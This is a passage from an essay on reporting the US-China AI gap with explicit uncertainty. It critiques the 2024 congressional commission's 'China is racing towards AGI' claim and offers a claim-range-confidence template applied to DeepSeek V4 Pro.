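The two ends of AISI's range come from different tests, so even when quoted in full it is easy to misread as a margin of error. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on short tasks and just under seven months behind on long simulated attacks. V4 did worse in the main simulated attack than an American model released seven months before it, so its lag there exceeded the published range. AISI gave less weight to the simulated attacks because it had fewer of them. Writing "four months on short tasks, about seven on long ones" would have been just as brief and harder to misunderstand.

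### A Manhattan Project for AGI

Claims about intent are harder to qualify because they often aren't based on measurements. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published an annual report whose first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI".

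The journalist Garrison Lovely searched the commission's report, which has 793 pages and 344 endnotes, for evidence of Helberg's claim that China was racing toward AGI. He found none. The report mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always in passages recommending that the United States pursue it. Reuters nevertheless printed the claim without challenging it, and far more people would read the short news story than the report. Lovely argued that the commission had not shown that China was racing, but he did not claim that it wasn't.

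Lovely also found basic mistakes. The commissioners referred to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and described the company OpenAI as a model. In a single sentence, they defined AGI both as systems "as good as or better than" people and as systems that would surpass the sharpest minds at every task. Those are different goals, and Congress would need to know which one it was funding.

A reader objected that Lovely's own evidence was thin, because China's 2017 AI plan, which Lovely cited, says little about what leaders privately wanted seven years later, and because someone can confuse product names and still be right about the importance of AGI. Lovely replied that the commission's failure to find evidence was itself evidence. This is partly right. The commission had staff and a strong reason to publish anything it found, so its failure counts against an open, well-documented race. It is much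 weaker evidence against a secret decision, because the commission could not have published classified material.

The recommendation might also make sense without Helberg's claim. Someone who thinks the first country to build AGI will gain a decisive advantage could want an American programme even if China showed no interest. But the commission would then have had to defend that belief, along with the cost and dangers of hurrying, and the claim that "China is racing" made this defence seem unnecessary.

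### The cost of being wrong in each direction

If Beijing is still undecided about pursuing AGI, exaggerating its drive to build it could help to create that drive. An American crash programme, justified as a response to a Chinese race, would give Chinese officials who want a race their best argument. Both countries would then have less time to make their systems safe. Lovely compared the commission's report to the missile gap, which helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency and justified a large military build-up.

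The evidence for provocation in this case is limited. In the two years after the commission's recommendation, China showed no public sign of a crash programme, so the recommendation alone does not seem to have caused one. A funded American programme would be a more serious test.

Understating China's progress is also risky. AISI treats the lag in cyber skills as time to prepare before abilities now limited to closed models become available without the same safeguards. If the true lag is four months and a hospital plans for twelve, its networks could be exposed for eight months. Officials who hear that American models are ahead and conclude that Chinese ones are harmless could also prepare too late.

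Some writers respond by leaning towards whichever mistake seems less dangerous, as the missile-gap estimators did when they assumed the worst. It is better to report the honest probability and let the people making the decision weigh the costs. If a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L should the danger prove real, it is worth taking when the probability p satisfies

p × L > C, or p > C / L

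Suppose, using invented numbers, that securing hospital networks costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 20, while a crash AGI programme costs 60 and would prevent a loss of 100. Securing the hospitals is worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above 5%. The programme is worthwhile only if the chance of the loss it would prevent is above 60%, and that threshold is higher still if the programme might itself provoke the race. An estimate of 30% for both dangers would justify securing the hospitals but not starting the programme. An analyst who raised the second estimate to 70% to be on the safe side would have made the decision for Congress without saying so.

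### A template

The directive's rules and the lessons of these cases fit into eight fields. The last column applies them to the misleading sentence "China is falling behind in the AI race".

| Field | What to state | Entry for DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Who can do what, or wants what | V4 trails the best American models |
| Measure | The test or other evidence | Months since an American model reached the same overall level on CAISI's nine tests |
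| Date | When the evidence applied | April 2026 |
| Range | Best estimate, lowest and highest | Eight months; six to nine |
| Confidence | How good the evidence is, and why | Moderate: Epoch AI's index matched V4 to the same American model, but outsiders can't inspect the private questions |
| Main assumption | What the conclusion depends on | The nine tests represent general ability |
| Source's interest | What the source gains if readers believe it | CAISI belongs to a government that wants to show American leadership |
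| What would change it | Evidence that would move the estimate | An independent private test that placed V4 level with American models from 2026 |

The range is a judgement, since CAISI published none. The low end allows for other Chinese models that CAISI left out and for a different mix of tests. The rewritten passage might be:

> In April 2026, DeepSeek's V4 Pro performed about as well on CAISI's tests as the best American model from eight months earlier. Among publicly released models, the true lag was likely (55–80%) between six and nine months. Confidence in this range is moderate, because a separate index gave a similar result but outsiders cannot check CAISI's private questions. The estimate assumes that the tests represent general ability. CAISI is also a US government body with an interest in the result, and an independent private test could change the estimate. This evaluation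 alone does not show whether the gap is growing.

A headline can't fit all of these details, but it can keep the claim, the measure and the source, as in "Top Chinese AI model about eight months behind US, American agency finds". The page already shows the date, and the first paragraph can give the range.

Helberg's "China is racing towards AGI" is much harder to repair because it doesn't specify who is acting or what they are doing. "China" could mean the Politburo, DeepSeek or a laboratory in Wuhan, and "racing" could mean anything from a hopeful speech to a state order for 100,000 chips. A writer has to specify both before adding a probability. "China's leaders will assign at least 100,000 advanced chips to a single AGI project by the end of 2027" is narrower than Helberg's claim, but two people who disagree about it can each give a probability and later find out whose was closer.
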